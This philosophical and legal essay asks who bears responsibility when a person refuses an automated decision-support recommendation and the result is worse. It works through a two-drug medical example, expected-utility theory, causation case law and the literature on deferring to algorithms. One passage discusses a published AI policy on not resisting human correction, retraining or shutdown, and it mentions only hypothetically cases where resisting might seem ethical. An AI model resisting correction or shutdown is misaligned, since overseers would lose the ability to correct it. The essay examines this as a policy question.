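# Who is responsible when a person refuses an automated recommendation and the result is worse

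## What it means to refuse an optimal recommendation

A decision-support system is software that compares a person's options and recommends one, but leaves the decision to the person. It recommends the option that scores highest on its own objective and probabilities. A refusal is a decision not to take that option, whether the person does something else or leaves things as they are. If a bad result follows, people often disagree about who is responsible because they mean different things by "worse" and "responsible".

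A hypothetical medical case helps distinguish the meanings. A seriously ill patient can have one of two drugs. Of patients like him, 6% die on drug A and 10% on drug B. The system recommends drug A. The doctor gives drug B, and the patient dies.

Across 1,000 such refusals, about 100 patients would die, roughly 40 more than if the doctors had followed the recommendation. Most patients survive on either drug, but refusing raises each patient's risk of death from about 6% to about 10%.

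### What "optimal" means

An optimal option is the one with the highest expected value: the average worth of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the usual formula, with "utility" for value:

EU(X) = Σ P_X(o) × U(o)

Here o stands for each possible outcome of an act X, P_X(o) is the probability of that outcome if the person chooses X, and U(o) is a number for how good it is. If survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, drug A has an expected value of 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.94, and drug B has 0.90.

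So drug A is optimal for a stated objective (survival), given stated probabilities, before anyone knows the result. Even a change to the inputs that looks minor can change the ranking. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of rain and the order of the outcomes, and still have good reason to choose differently.

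Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that are hard to compare on one scale, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk among the main challenges to it. A doctor who distrusts the 6% because it comes from a handful of patients is raising the problem of imprecise probabilities.

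### Three meanings of "worse"

A refusal is worse in expectation if the option the person chose had a lower expected value than the recommended one at the time of the choice. By the system's figures, drug B is worse in expectation by 0.04, and that would still be true if the patient had survived.

However, the doctor's figures may differ from the system's. Suppose she knows that the patient had an earlier reaction to drug A, which nobody entered in his record, and that this raises his risk on drug A to 20%. Drug B would then halve his risk, so refusing drug A is a good decision, even though one patient in ten will still die on drug B. If she instead gave drug B out of habit, without looking at either figure, her refusal would be a bad decision even if the patient survived, as nine in ten would.

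A refusal is worse in fact if its result is worse than the recommended option would have produced. A choice can be better in fact but worse in expectation, as in a case that Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a physician, is treating a man for a minor skin complaint. One drug is certain to cure him partially, which is worth 40. Each of two others has, on her evidence, an even chance of curing him completely (worth 50) and of killing him (worth −100), so each has an expected value of −25. In fact, one of the risky drugs would cure him and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If she chose a risky drug and it happened to cure him, the result would be better than the safe drug's, even though her choice had a much lower expected value and, on her evidence, an even chance of killing him.

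Zimmerman concludes that a person ought to do what is best in expectation. Smith replies that his argument proves too much, and her counter-example resembles a refusal. Harry, another physician, has a patient with a tremor. He can leave it untreated, with a worst possible value of −30, or choose between two treatments whose worst outcomes, which include losing the use of a hand, have values of −110 and −160. He does not know the probabilities. A senior colleague reliably tells him that leaving the tremor untreated does not maximise expected value, and he believes it. Smith holds that a conscientious doctor could still leave it untreated, since he would not risk the patient's hand on unknown odds. If that is right, a person can reasonably refuse an option while believing that it, or a similar one, is better in expectation. The case does not apply directly to the two drugs, because the doctor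 there knows both risks, and because Harry's colleague rules out one option without identifying the best.

The third meaning concerns values that the system's objective leaves out. The system in the example counts only survival. Suppose that drug A leaves every survivor with lasting nerve pain, and that the patient values life with the pain at some fraction w of life without it. Drug A is then worth 0.94w to him and drug B is still worth 0.90, so drug B is better whenever w is below about 0.957. The refusal is worse for survival and better for the patient as he sees it. (How often real systems omit something of this kind is an empirical matter.)

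People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a case in which a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but relieves pain and lengthens life for the rest. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though they had all the information the physician had. A preregistered replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same bias. Baron and Hershey do accept that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A hospital committee that knows only the recommendation, the refusal and the death is in that position. Once the committee learns about the earlier drug reaction,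 the death is no further evidence about the quality of her choice.

### What "responsible" can mean

In everyday speech, "responsibility" often just means obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets this use aside, since the doctor had obligations to her patient before anything went wrong. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2010) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses them to identify common sources of dispute. Five kinds of responsibility matter in the doctor's case.

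A person is causally responsible for a result to the extent that their choice made a difference to it, whether or not they were at fault. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) holds that a cause need only be a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result, and need not be the most important one. The doctor's choice raised the patient's risk from 6% to 10%, but the probability that it caused this particular death needs a separate calculation.

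A person is blameworthy if it is fitting to blame them, given what they knew, could control and had reason to do. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a guest who breaks a Ming vase because a running child knocks him into it. He helped to cause the breakage, but he is not to blame because he had no control over it. The doctor had control and knew both risks, so whether she is blameworthy depends on her reason for preferring drug B.

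Some writers hold that a person can be responsible for a result without being at fault. This outcome responsibility brings credit for good results and discredit for bad ones. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré developed the best-known version. A *Book Review* of his *Responsibility and Fault* (1999) explains that, in his view, intervening in the world is enough to make a person responsible. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, also separates responsibility from fault but does not define responsibility by causal links between the person and the outcome. On either account, the doctor may have to regard herself as responsible for the death even if drug B was the right choice.

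Answerability is the duty to explain oneself. Duff points out that if a driver tells you he ran into your parked car, you would not blame him straight away, but you would expect an explanation and could fairly criticise him for walking off with a shrug. If he says he swerved to avoid a child, he admits that he did the damage but is not to blame for it, while avoiding a snail would not be a good enough reason. The doctor likewise owes the patient's family an explanation of why she set the recommendation aside, and the earlier drug reaction would be a good reason.

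Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a loss. According to Porter and colleagues, a claimant in the common-law tort of negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The doctor would therefore be liable in negligence only if her refusal fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and caused the death. People can also be liable without being to blame. Duff cites a man who was guilty of the English offence of being found drunk on a highway, even though police officers had carried him there.

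Some of these kinds of responsibility require that a person caused a death, but causing it is never enough to establish them. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises investigators of patient-safety incidents against using the word "cause" because people strongly associate it with blame. They think this worry is overstated, as long as investigators remember that blame and liability require much more than causation.

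### Who might bear the loss

The candidates are the doctor who refused, the developer of the system, the hospital that deployed it, the patient himself, and no one.

"The developer" can refer to many people and companies. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) describes software that measures part of the brain on a scan and classifies it as healthy or abnormal. If an abnormality is missed, the error might lie with the maker of the scanner, the supplier of the image-processing software, the managers of the reference atlas of an average brain, the researchers who decided which features to measure, or the programmers. It might also lie with a clinician who thinks the system's result is wrong and overrules it. In the drug example, the system recommended the safer drug, so a complaint against the developer or the hospital has to concern something other than the choice of drug.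 Perhaps the screen showed "drug A" without the two risks, or the hospital gave the doctor one minute to decide.

The patient suffers the harm, and his family pays the financial cost unless somebody compensates them. He may also share the responsibility if he knew the risks and asked for drug B.

It is also possible that nobody is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) describes a nurse who follows hospital guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, responsibility passes to the people who wrote them. If they were sound, there may be no one to hold responsible, because even the best guidelines fail some patients. The same is true of drug A. If every doctor followed the recommendation, 60 patients in 1,000 would still die, even if nobody did anything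 wrong.

Most writers do not count the system itself among those responsible. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they deny that such systems are moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Alrawashdeh appeals to the nature of blame, arguing that it makes sense to resent a person who punches you but not a cat that bites you, and that a computer without consciousness or feeling can grasp moral reasons no better than the cat can. Verdicchio and Perin raise the practical worry that assigning responsibility to a machine may take it away from the people behind it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue instead that artificial agents can count as moral agents. Even on their view, there is little to blame the system for here, since it recommended the drug with the lower risk.

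### Refusing for oneself and for someone else

If the patient had refused drug A himself, he would have accepted the extra four points of risk for himself, and a dread of nerve pain would have been reason enough. When the doctor refuses it, she accepts that risk on his behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses, among other moral questions, imposing risks and respecting other people's preferences about risk. If the doctor should respect those preferences, she should use the patient's value of w, and her own view of the pain does not justify a refusal that he would reject.

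Consent can also be a reason not to follow a recommendation. Verdicchio and Perin hold that patients have a right to an explanation of their treatment and not to undergo it without informed consent. A doctor who cannot explain why the system favours drug A will struggle to meet that standard, however good the drug is.

Observers do not fully excuse people who risk only their own lives. When the patient made the decision in Baron and Hershey's heart case, the students' average rating of his decision was 1.00 if he lived and 0.75 if he died. In a parallel case about a liver operation, the averages were 1.05 and 0.35.

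There are four main views on who should bear the loss when a refusal turns out worse. The first is that refusing the better option makes a person responsible for the result, good or bad. The second is that a person deserves blame only if the refusal was unreasonable given what they knew at the time. The third is that someone who lets harm happen by refusing and leaving things as they are is less responsible than someone who causes it. The fourth is that designers and institutions should bear the loss because they built and controlled the arrangement in which the person had to decide.

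## The view that whoever refuses owns the result

The system in the example displayed drug A on the doctor's screen, and nobody prevented her from choosing it, but she gave drug B. On the view that whoever refuses owns the result, she is responsible for the patient's death as long as she acted freely and knew what she was doing. Defenders of the view can appeal to a legal doctrine about causation, an argument about fairness, and the way decent people react when they harm someone by accident.

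### Free and informed acts

In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked how people pick out one cause from the many conditions without which a harm would not have happened. A fire needs oxygen, but people name the dropped cigarette as its cause. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws two main principles from their answer. People look for whatever departed from the normal course of events, and they give a special place to free and deliberate human action. If someone's free, deliberate and informed act comes between an earlier event and the harm, people trace the harm back to that act and no further. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act) and say it breaks the chain of causation. An omission can break the chain too, so the principle could also apply to a doctor who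 refuses a recommendation by doing nothing.

*Causing trouble* (2007) describes *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, an English manslaughter case in which the House of Lords relied on the principle. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because Bosque had a choice and knew what he was doing. They quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging a person to act may make the act much more likely, but does not cause it the way a stove makes a kettle boil.

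The argument looks even stronger in the doctor's case, because the system recommended the drug less likely to kill the patient, whereas Kennedy supplied the drug that killed Bosque. If a supplier does not cause what an informed adult does with heroin, it is hard to see how a developer could cause a doctor to turn down good advice.

The Lords allowed exceptions, including duress, deception and mistake. If the screen showed "drug A" without the two risks, the doctor may have refused freely but without the information she needed, and the developer could not use her choice as a defence. Hart and Honoré's wording is also narrower than the Lords'. As Summers quotes it, the later person must intend to exploit the situation that the earlier event created. The doctor had no such intention, since she was trying to treat her patient. The view therefore depends on the Lords' broader version, which requires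 only a voluntary and informed decision.

Courts have not applied even that version consistently. In *R v Blaue*, for example, a stabbed woman refused a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. She had thought carefully about her decision, yet the court held that her attacker caused her death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) suggests that the difference may lie in the pressure on the victim. Kennedy did not force any choice on Bosque, but the attacker forced the woman to choose between accepting and refusing treatment. In the drug example, the illness forced the choice, and neither the developer nor the hospital caused the illness. The doctor's refusal is closer to Bosque's act in that respect.

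The same article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which one person can cause another's voluntary act. If only a very strong stimulus from the first person could have led the second to act, the act belongs to both. The article applies this to a woman named Wallace, who poured acid over a former lover while he slept. He lived in constant pain with wounds that would not heal, and when doctors ruled out any improvement he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. His decision was slow and well informed, but the article argues that his death belonged at least as much to Wallace as to him. The jury did not find that she had caused his death, and convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. On Feinberg's account, a hospital that threatened to dismiss doctors for prescribing an expensive drug A would own part of any refusal that followed.

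Even if nobody pressured the doctor, other people may own the result along with her. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* questions why adding a later person's contribution should subtract an earlier one. If one man hires another to commit a murder, the killer contributes exactly as much to the death as he would have alone. The entry says common-law courts normally hold everyone who made a substantial contribution fully responsible. In an example from *Novus Actus and Beyond*, a police officer shoots at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a human shield. The officer can be liable for negligence while the suspect remains responsible for the death. The doctrine gives good grounds for holding the doctor responsible, but much weaker grounds for holding her solely responsible.

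### Taking the bad results with the good

Honoré's later argument, in *Responsibility and Fault* (2002 edition), does not depend on breaking the chain of causation. He holds that to act is to take on certain risks, so responsibility can be a matter of luck. People take credit for successes that owe something to luck, so it would be unfair of them to disown their failures. Adams quotes Honoré's principle that if a person stands to gain from an uncertain situation over which he has some control, it is fair that he should bear the losses too. Otherwise, he would keep the gains while others bore the losses.

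Adams illustrates the idea with Ed, a building contractor who agrees to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed plans carefully, but an unlikely run of strikes, accidents and bad weather delays the work. Although he is not at fault, he owes the college an apology and an explanation, and he may have to accept a smaller payment. Adams thinks this is fair largely because the college leaves Ed free to choose his suppliers and arrange the work. All his decisions carry risks, and he owns those risks because the decisions are his. His subcontractors also own some of the risks, but only for the parts of the project they control. Adams adds that people find it easier to tolerate one another's freedom to take risks when those who take them accept responsibility for what happens.

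A doctor with the authority to refuse a recommendation has freedom of this kind. If 1,000 doctors each give drug B to one patient, about 900 of the patients will survive. If the doctors accept thanks from those 900 families, they cannot reasonably tell the other 100 families that they had no part in the deaths.

The argument works less well as a defence of refusing. By the system's figures, the doctors' refusals led to about 40 more deaths. Honoré thought outcome responsibility was fair because people of ordinary ability gain more credit than discredit over a lifetime. A doctor who regularly refuses better advice does not gain in this way from her refusals. But if each of the 1,000 patients had the unrecorded drug reaction, 200 would die on drug A and only 100 on drug B. Doctors who noticed the reaction and refused drug A could take credit for saving about 100 lives, but they would still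 own the 100 deaths on drug B.

Adams also notes that Ed could fairly object to a contract that made him pay for delays but gave him no reasonable chance of a profit. A hospital makes a similarly one-sided bargain if it investigates every refusal that ends in a death and never records the refusals that save someone. (Such refusals are easy to miss, because nobody sees the patient die on the drug that he did not receive.)

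### Agent-regret

*Moral Luck*, a 1976 paper by the philosopher Bernard Williams, describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab, because he regrets having killed the child and not only that the child died. He may want to make amends, though he knows nothing could make up for the death. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him it was not his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too easily.

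If agent-regret is appropriate, a person can be connected to a result without being at fault. The doctor who gave drug B because of the earlier reaction has nothing to reproach herself for, but it would be strange if she thought about the death exactly as a colleague on another ward did. Gardner makes a related point about answerability in *Strict Liability in Private Law*. If having to offer a justification or an excuse is itself a moral consequence of acting, then even blameless actions can have unwelcome moral consequences for the people who perform them.

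A sceptic can reply that the driver's feeling is understandable but mistaken, and that his friends are right when they tell him so. The feeling alone does not settle the matter, but it does fit a wider practice. In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility* (2007), Zipursky defends the way tort law, criminal law and everyday morality all treat a person differently depending on whether an act ends in injury, although he admits that this kind of luck seems paradoxical.

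A bigger difficulty is that agent-regret is not specific to refusals. Williams's driver did not refuse anything. A doctor who follows the recommendation will still have some patients who die on the drug she gave them, and agent-regret is as fitting for her as for the doctor who refused. Honoré's argument is equally broad, since a doctor who follows good advice also takes a risk and enjoys the credit when it succeeds. Both arguments support the claim that whoever *decides* owns the result. To single out the person who refuses, one must add that she departed from what was normal or from what was best.

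### What makes a choice one's own

A refusal can be the doctor's own act in name only. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) lists control and knowledge as the two usual conditions for moral responsibility. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility does not require the power to do otherwise. For example, suppose a learner steers a dual-control car to the right while an instructor sits ready to take over if she turns left. She could not have made the car go left, but she steered it right for her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. A person has it when her action comes from her own decision process and that process responds to reasons.

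The process is her own if she has come to see herself as the source of what it produces and as a fair target for others' praise and blame. It responds to reasons if it passes two tests. First, she must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. Second, in at least one possible situation, the same process must lead her to act on a good reason to do something else. The second test is deliberately weak, because people who see what they should do and fail to do it are still responsible.

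Suppose the hospital gave the doctor one minute to decide. If she would have changed her mind had the screen put the risk of death on drug B at 50%, her hurried decision still responded to reasons, and it was hers. If she would have dismissed the screen whatever it displayed, because she had no time to read it, her decision did not respond to the reasons on it. She might still be responsible through an earlier choice. For example, she may have trained herself not to look by dismissing hundreds of recommendations unread during quiet shifts, when she had time to read them.

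The result is different when a person refuses under pressure. A doctor who gives drug B because her manager threatens to dismiss her for prescribing drug A is responding to reasons, since keeping her job is a reason. By Fischer and Ravizza's test she has guidance control and the choice is hers, although the threat may excuse her. The Lords in Kennedy's case would not hold her to a decision made under duress in the same way. A defender of the view therefore has to decide whether a person still owns an excusable refusal. It seems better to say that she does, and that the manager owns it too, because otherwise the doctor would have nothing to explain to the family. But time limits and threats can leave a person with formal authority and almost no control, which is a main argument for placing the loss on institutions.

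Guidance control also leaves out how much of a result a person owns. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) argues that even Fischer and Ravizza do not deal systematically with partial responsibility for outcomes, and proposes to base it on partial causal contribution. In the case of the two drugs, saying that the doctor is fully responsible for the death would ignore the danger the patient was in whatever the doctor did.

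### When patients refuse for themselves

The view is most persuasive when the person who refuses is also the person who suffers. *Law of medicine and the individual* (Arden, 2017) opens with the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1914 statement that every adult of sound mind has the right to decide what happens to his own body. If a patient turns down a treatment and understands what he is doing, there is a strong case that he is responsible for the loss.

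People must understand the risks of refusing before they are responsible for the result. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), Dr Thomas advised his patient Rena Truman to have a smear test for cervical cancer. She declined, and he did not explain the danger of going without it. She later died of the disease, and her children sued him. A jury found for the doctor, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment. It held that a doctor must tell a patient who declines a recommended test or treatment about the material risks of declining, meaning those that a reasonable person would want to know about before deciding. Knowing what her doctor recommended and being free to refuse it was not enough to make Truman responsible for the loss.

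English law takes a similar position on patients who accept treatment without being warned of its risks. Dignity in Care's *New Rules of Consent* reproduces part of a judgment under which a patient has a claim in negligence if he suffered harm from a risk that the doctor did not disclose, a reasonably careful doctor who respected his right to decide would have disclosed it, and he would have avoided the harm if he had been told. The judgment also cites Lord Scarman's observation that doctors aim at health and the relief of pain, while a patient may have other objectives and values.

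These rules suggest that before the loss becomes his, the patient choosing between the two drugs must be told the risk of death on each, and that drug A may leave him with lasting nerve pain. Telling him only that "the system recommends drug A" would not be enough. If he has been told the risks and asks for drug B because he dreads the pain, the extra risk of death is his. If nobody told him the risk of death on each drug, and he would have chosen drug A had he known, the person who should have told him cannot rely on his refusal.

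### When doctors and judges refuse for someone else

Informed refusal makes a patient responsible for a loss because he accepts a risk to himself. When a doctor refuses drug A on his behalf, her knowledge cannot replace his consent. She may be responsible for the result, but he is the one who dies. A judge's refusal also affects other people. If the judge rejects a recommendation to release a prisoner, the prisoner loses his liberty. If the judge rejects a recommendation to detain him, a stranger may become the victim of a crime. Neither the prisoner nor the stranger agreed to accept the consequences, however free and well informed the judge was.

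*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that people with special duties to those affected, such as doctors and judges, should still make grave decisions even if a system makes better ones. The argument applies even to a system that always agrees with human experts. Susienka holds that someone facing a life sentence or the loss of a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for them and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. It involves more than being accountable for mistakes, because the person must bear the weight of correct decisions too.

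Susienka bases the argument on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to people simply as human moral agents. A doctor who merely reports the system's output has not endorsed the treatment for this patient, and the system cannot endorse it either, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Susienka thinks that handing over decisions also harms the people who do it, because they lose the habit of making moral judgements and of feeling responsible for their society.

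She overstates part of her argument when she writes that probability reveals nothing about any individual case. If that were true, the 6% and the 10% would give the doctor no reason to prefer either drug for this patient. Her demand for attention to the individual is easier to defend, because the system did not have the patient's earlier drug reaction, and a doctor who regards the decision as her own is more likely to look for it.

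Susienka's argument applies equally to accepting a recommendation. A doctor who gives the recommended drug after thinking about the patient bears the moral weight as much as one who refuses it. The argument also doesn't show that a worse decision by a person is better overall than a good one by a machine. Susienka allows that handing decisions over to machines might sometimes be best, and that some people might prefer it, such as those whom human judges have treated with prejudice. She also doubts that a power to override the system would be enough, because people who have it are often reluctant to use it.

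Developers of AI systems must decide more generally whether a system should accept correction from people when it may be right and they may be wrong. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Claude may still disagree openly and decline to help with something it judges to be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that this policy could have real drawbacks, including in cases where resisting would have been the ethical thing to do, but says it accepts them and wants Claude to accept them too.

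Anthropic's reason is that people cannot yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to know when to trust it over themselves. If that is right, accepting correction may be the best policy even though some corrections make things worse. However, a company can accept that harm without suffering it. When a mistaken correction harms a user or a bystander, that person is in the same position as the doctor's patient. Anthropic's statement explains why people should have the last word, but not who should compensate those they harm by using it badly.

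### Owning a result without being at fault

Suppose again that the doctor refused drug A because of the earlier reaction, and that her patient was the one in ten who died on drug B. She had halved his risk. It seems unjust to tell her that she owns his death, because only luck separates her from a doctor whose patient lived.

Honoré and Adams would reply that a person can own a result without being at fault for it. Adams points out that it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. It would have been wrong for the doctor to choose her patient's death, but she was right to accept a 10% risk of it when the alternative was a 20% risk. Owning the death means she should speak to the family herself, explain her decision, and make sure the hospital records the reaction so that staff can protect other patients. For Adams, duties of repair like these usually extend a responsibility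 the person already had. The doctor was responsible for the patient's health before anything went wrong, and she should still care about what follows the death.

This answers the charge of injustice, but it makes the view much less useful for deciding who should pay. Honoré himself treats blame and legal liability as a further question. The doctor who noticed the reaction and the doctor who gave drug B out of habit both own their patients' deaths, and ownership alone gives no reason to treat them differently. It also gives no reason to charge either of them more than a doctor who followed the recommendation and lost a patient on drug A. Ed has to accept a smaller payment because he signed a contract that required it, hoping to profit. Few doctors have agreed to anything similar, so a hospital that wants a doctor to pay for a refusal needs to show something more, most obviously that she had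 no good reason to refuse.

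## The view that only an unreasonable refusal is blameworthy

On this view, a person is to blame for refusing a recommendation only if the refusal was unreasonable given the information she had at the time. The doctor who refused drug A because of the unrecorded reaction is therefore not to blame for her patient's death, but the doctor who gave drug B out of habit is.

Those cases are easy, but it is harder to judge a doctor who has some reason for refusing, such as a feeling that the patient is frailer than his record suggests, and who also knows that the system is right more often than she is. To decide whether she is blameworthy, the view needs an account of when it is reasonable to refuse a recommendation from a more accurate system.

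### The duty to use the more accurate method

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people: the clinical method, in which a professional considers the facts and forms an opinion, and the statistical method, in which a formula or table combines the facts. He concluded in 1954 that the statistical method was almost always at least as accurate. Grove and Meehl later argued that it is therefore wrong for professionals to rely on their own judgement instead (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

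Some professionals object that using a formula treats the client as an object and spoils a personal relationship. Grove and Meehl reply by citing Thomas Aquinas, who held that loving someone means willing that person's good. They argue that a professional with the power to decide should therefore make the decision most likely to be best for the client. Choosing a less accurate method because it feels warmer uses the client as a means to serve the professional's own feelings, which Kant's ethics forbids. They say the objection "commits an immorality behind a moral mask". They also deny that using statistics makes anyone cold, since a physician who prescribes penicillin because studies favour it can still listen to the patient with sympathy.

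Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, with his choice of two revolvers. One has a single round in its six chambers and the other has five. He would be foolish to think the odds made no difference just because he will play only once. The same goes for a patient choosing between a 6% and a 10% risk of death.

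A professional can't avoid the choice by saying that she uses both methods, because the two can disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school has to admit or reject him. Doing nothing also has likely results, so a doctor who leaves a patient untreated has relied on a prediction too.

In *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (2005) argues that professionals should use a statistical rule whenever one is available for the prediction they need. He reaches this conclusion from either of two principles, that professionals owe their clients the best predictions possible or that they should not attempt what they cannot do. They may modify the rule, but only systematically, and the modified rule must undergo the same kind of evaluation as the original. Dawes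 writes that to assume clinicians can do better, on the strength of self-confidence or plausibility alone, "is simply unethical".

By this standard, the doctor who refuses a recommendation because her patient looks frail is at fault, however sure she feels, unless there is evidence that such impressions improve on the system's recommendations. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians in each, in which only one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who has never kept a record of her predictions has no grounds for assuming she is one of those exceptions.

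However, people who use a wrong method are not necessarily to blame for it. Grove and Meehl accuse many clinicians of unethical behaviour, but they also think that poor education is probably the main reason clinicians resist formulas, and that many have never heard of the research. A doctor whose teachers never mentioned it may be using a worse method through no fault of her own, but a doctor who has seen the system's results alongside hers does not have that excuse.

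Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts Meehl's findings but argues that formulas win almost by definition once people agree to judge predictions by their average success. To prove this, he sorts people into groups with identical records. Let x be the data in a record, n_x the number of people with that record, and N the total number of people. Let q_x be the fraction of the group to whom some event happens, such as a relapse. If p(x) is the prediction for the group, and S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome is y (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), then the average score is:

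S_avg = Σ_x (n_x / N) × [q_x S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p(x), 0)]

The best prediction for each group therefore depends only on q_x and the scoring rule. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with the same record will relapse. Predicting a relapse for all of them will be right 70 times. A doctor who predicts a relapse for 70 of them, but can't tell which 70 will relapse, will be right 58 times on average (49 correct predictions of relapse and 9 of recovery).

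The proof assumes that everyone with the same record gets the same prediction. It does not cover a doctor who knows something missing from the record, because she can tell apart patients whom the formula has to treat alike. The proof also applies only to questions with a short list of possible answers. Recht points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. Meehl's and Dawes's argument is strongest against a doctor who has the same information and aim as the system and refuses because she trusts herself more.

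### Replacing one's own reasons

Pre-emption is the view that a better judge's verdict should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for authorities that direct people's actions, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers what pre-emption would mean for AI systems. On this view, if a system is a reliable authority on some subject, its user should believe its output and set aside her own reasons for and against.

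The main support for pre-emption is the track-record argument, which Lange credits to Raz and Zagzebski. It can be illustrated with 1,000 choices between two options, of which the system gets 900 right and the doctor 800:

1. When the doctor and the system agree, it makes no difference which of them she follows.
2. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The system is right 100 more times overall, so it must be right in 100 more of the disagreements. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 260 times, and the system will be right in 180 of those cases and the doctor in 80.
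3. If she always follows the system, she will be right 900 times. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right about 850 times.
4. Giving her own view some of the say therefore makes her less accurate, and she does best by setting it aside.

Step 3 depends on the words "chosen at random". If the doctor can pick out some of the 80 cases in which she is right, she can do better than 900. Suppose that in 40 of the disagreements she has information the system lacks, and is right in 35 of them. Refusing only in those 40 cases would raise her total to 930. The argument shows that she should not refuse merely because she disagrees, but not whether she can recognise the exceptions.

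Lange thinks that the standard objections to pre-emption are even stronger when the authority is an AI system. Like a human expert, a system can miss something that a layperson knows, but because the system is usually right, its user may assume that it has already taken her information into account. A human expert faced with a case beyond her competence may hesitate or contradict herself, whereas a system may show no such signs. And a doctor who puts aside her own reasoning may have nothing to replace it, because many systems give a result without reasons that she can examine.

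A defender of pre-emption could reply that the doctor who knows about the drug reaction has learned that the system lacks a relevant fact, and can therefore deny that it is an authority on this patient. This reply is sensible, but the defender who makes it concedes that the doctor must keep thinking about the case to notice that the fact is missing.

### When to withhold deference

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which a system's output counts as a strong reason alongside the user's own reasons. By default she should defer to a system with a proven advantage, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

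- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable. For example, its developers tested it on adults and the patient is a child.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence of bias or recurring errors. The system may have repeatedly underestimated the risk of drug A for people with kidney disease.
- **Conflicting authority:** a person or system of comparable reliability disagrees.
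- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the unrecorded drug reaction.

These conditions give the view a workable test of blame. A doctor who refuses because of the earlier reaction meets the last condition, and one who refuses out of habit meets none of them. The conditions also cover a system that was good but is now out of date. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades, though they become ineffective within years. A doctor who knows that her risk assessment is 20 years old has a reason to doubt its figures, but she would still need some reason to think her own were better.

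In practice, Lange's view is closer to pre-emption than it first seems. When none of the four conditions applies, the user defers to the system and does not change her mind because of reasons it has already considered. The main difference is that she has to stay alert for exceptions, which Lange thinks would also help experts keep their skills. He adds that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, although some narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close. If a hospital cannot show that its system is reliable, a doctor can reasonably distrust it without special knowledge of the patient.

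### Disagreeing with a system that cannot argue back

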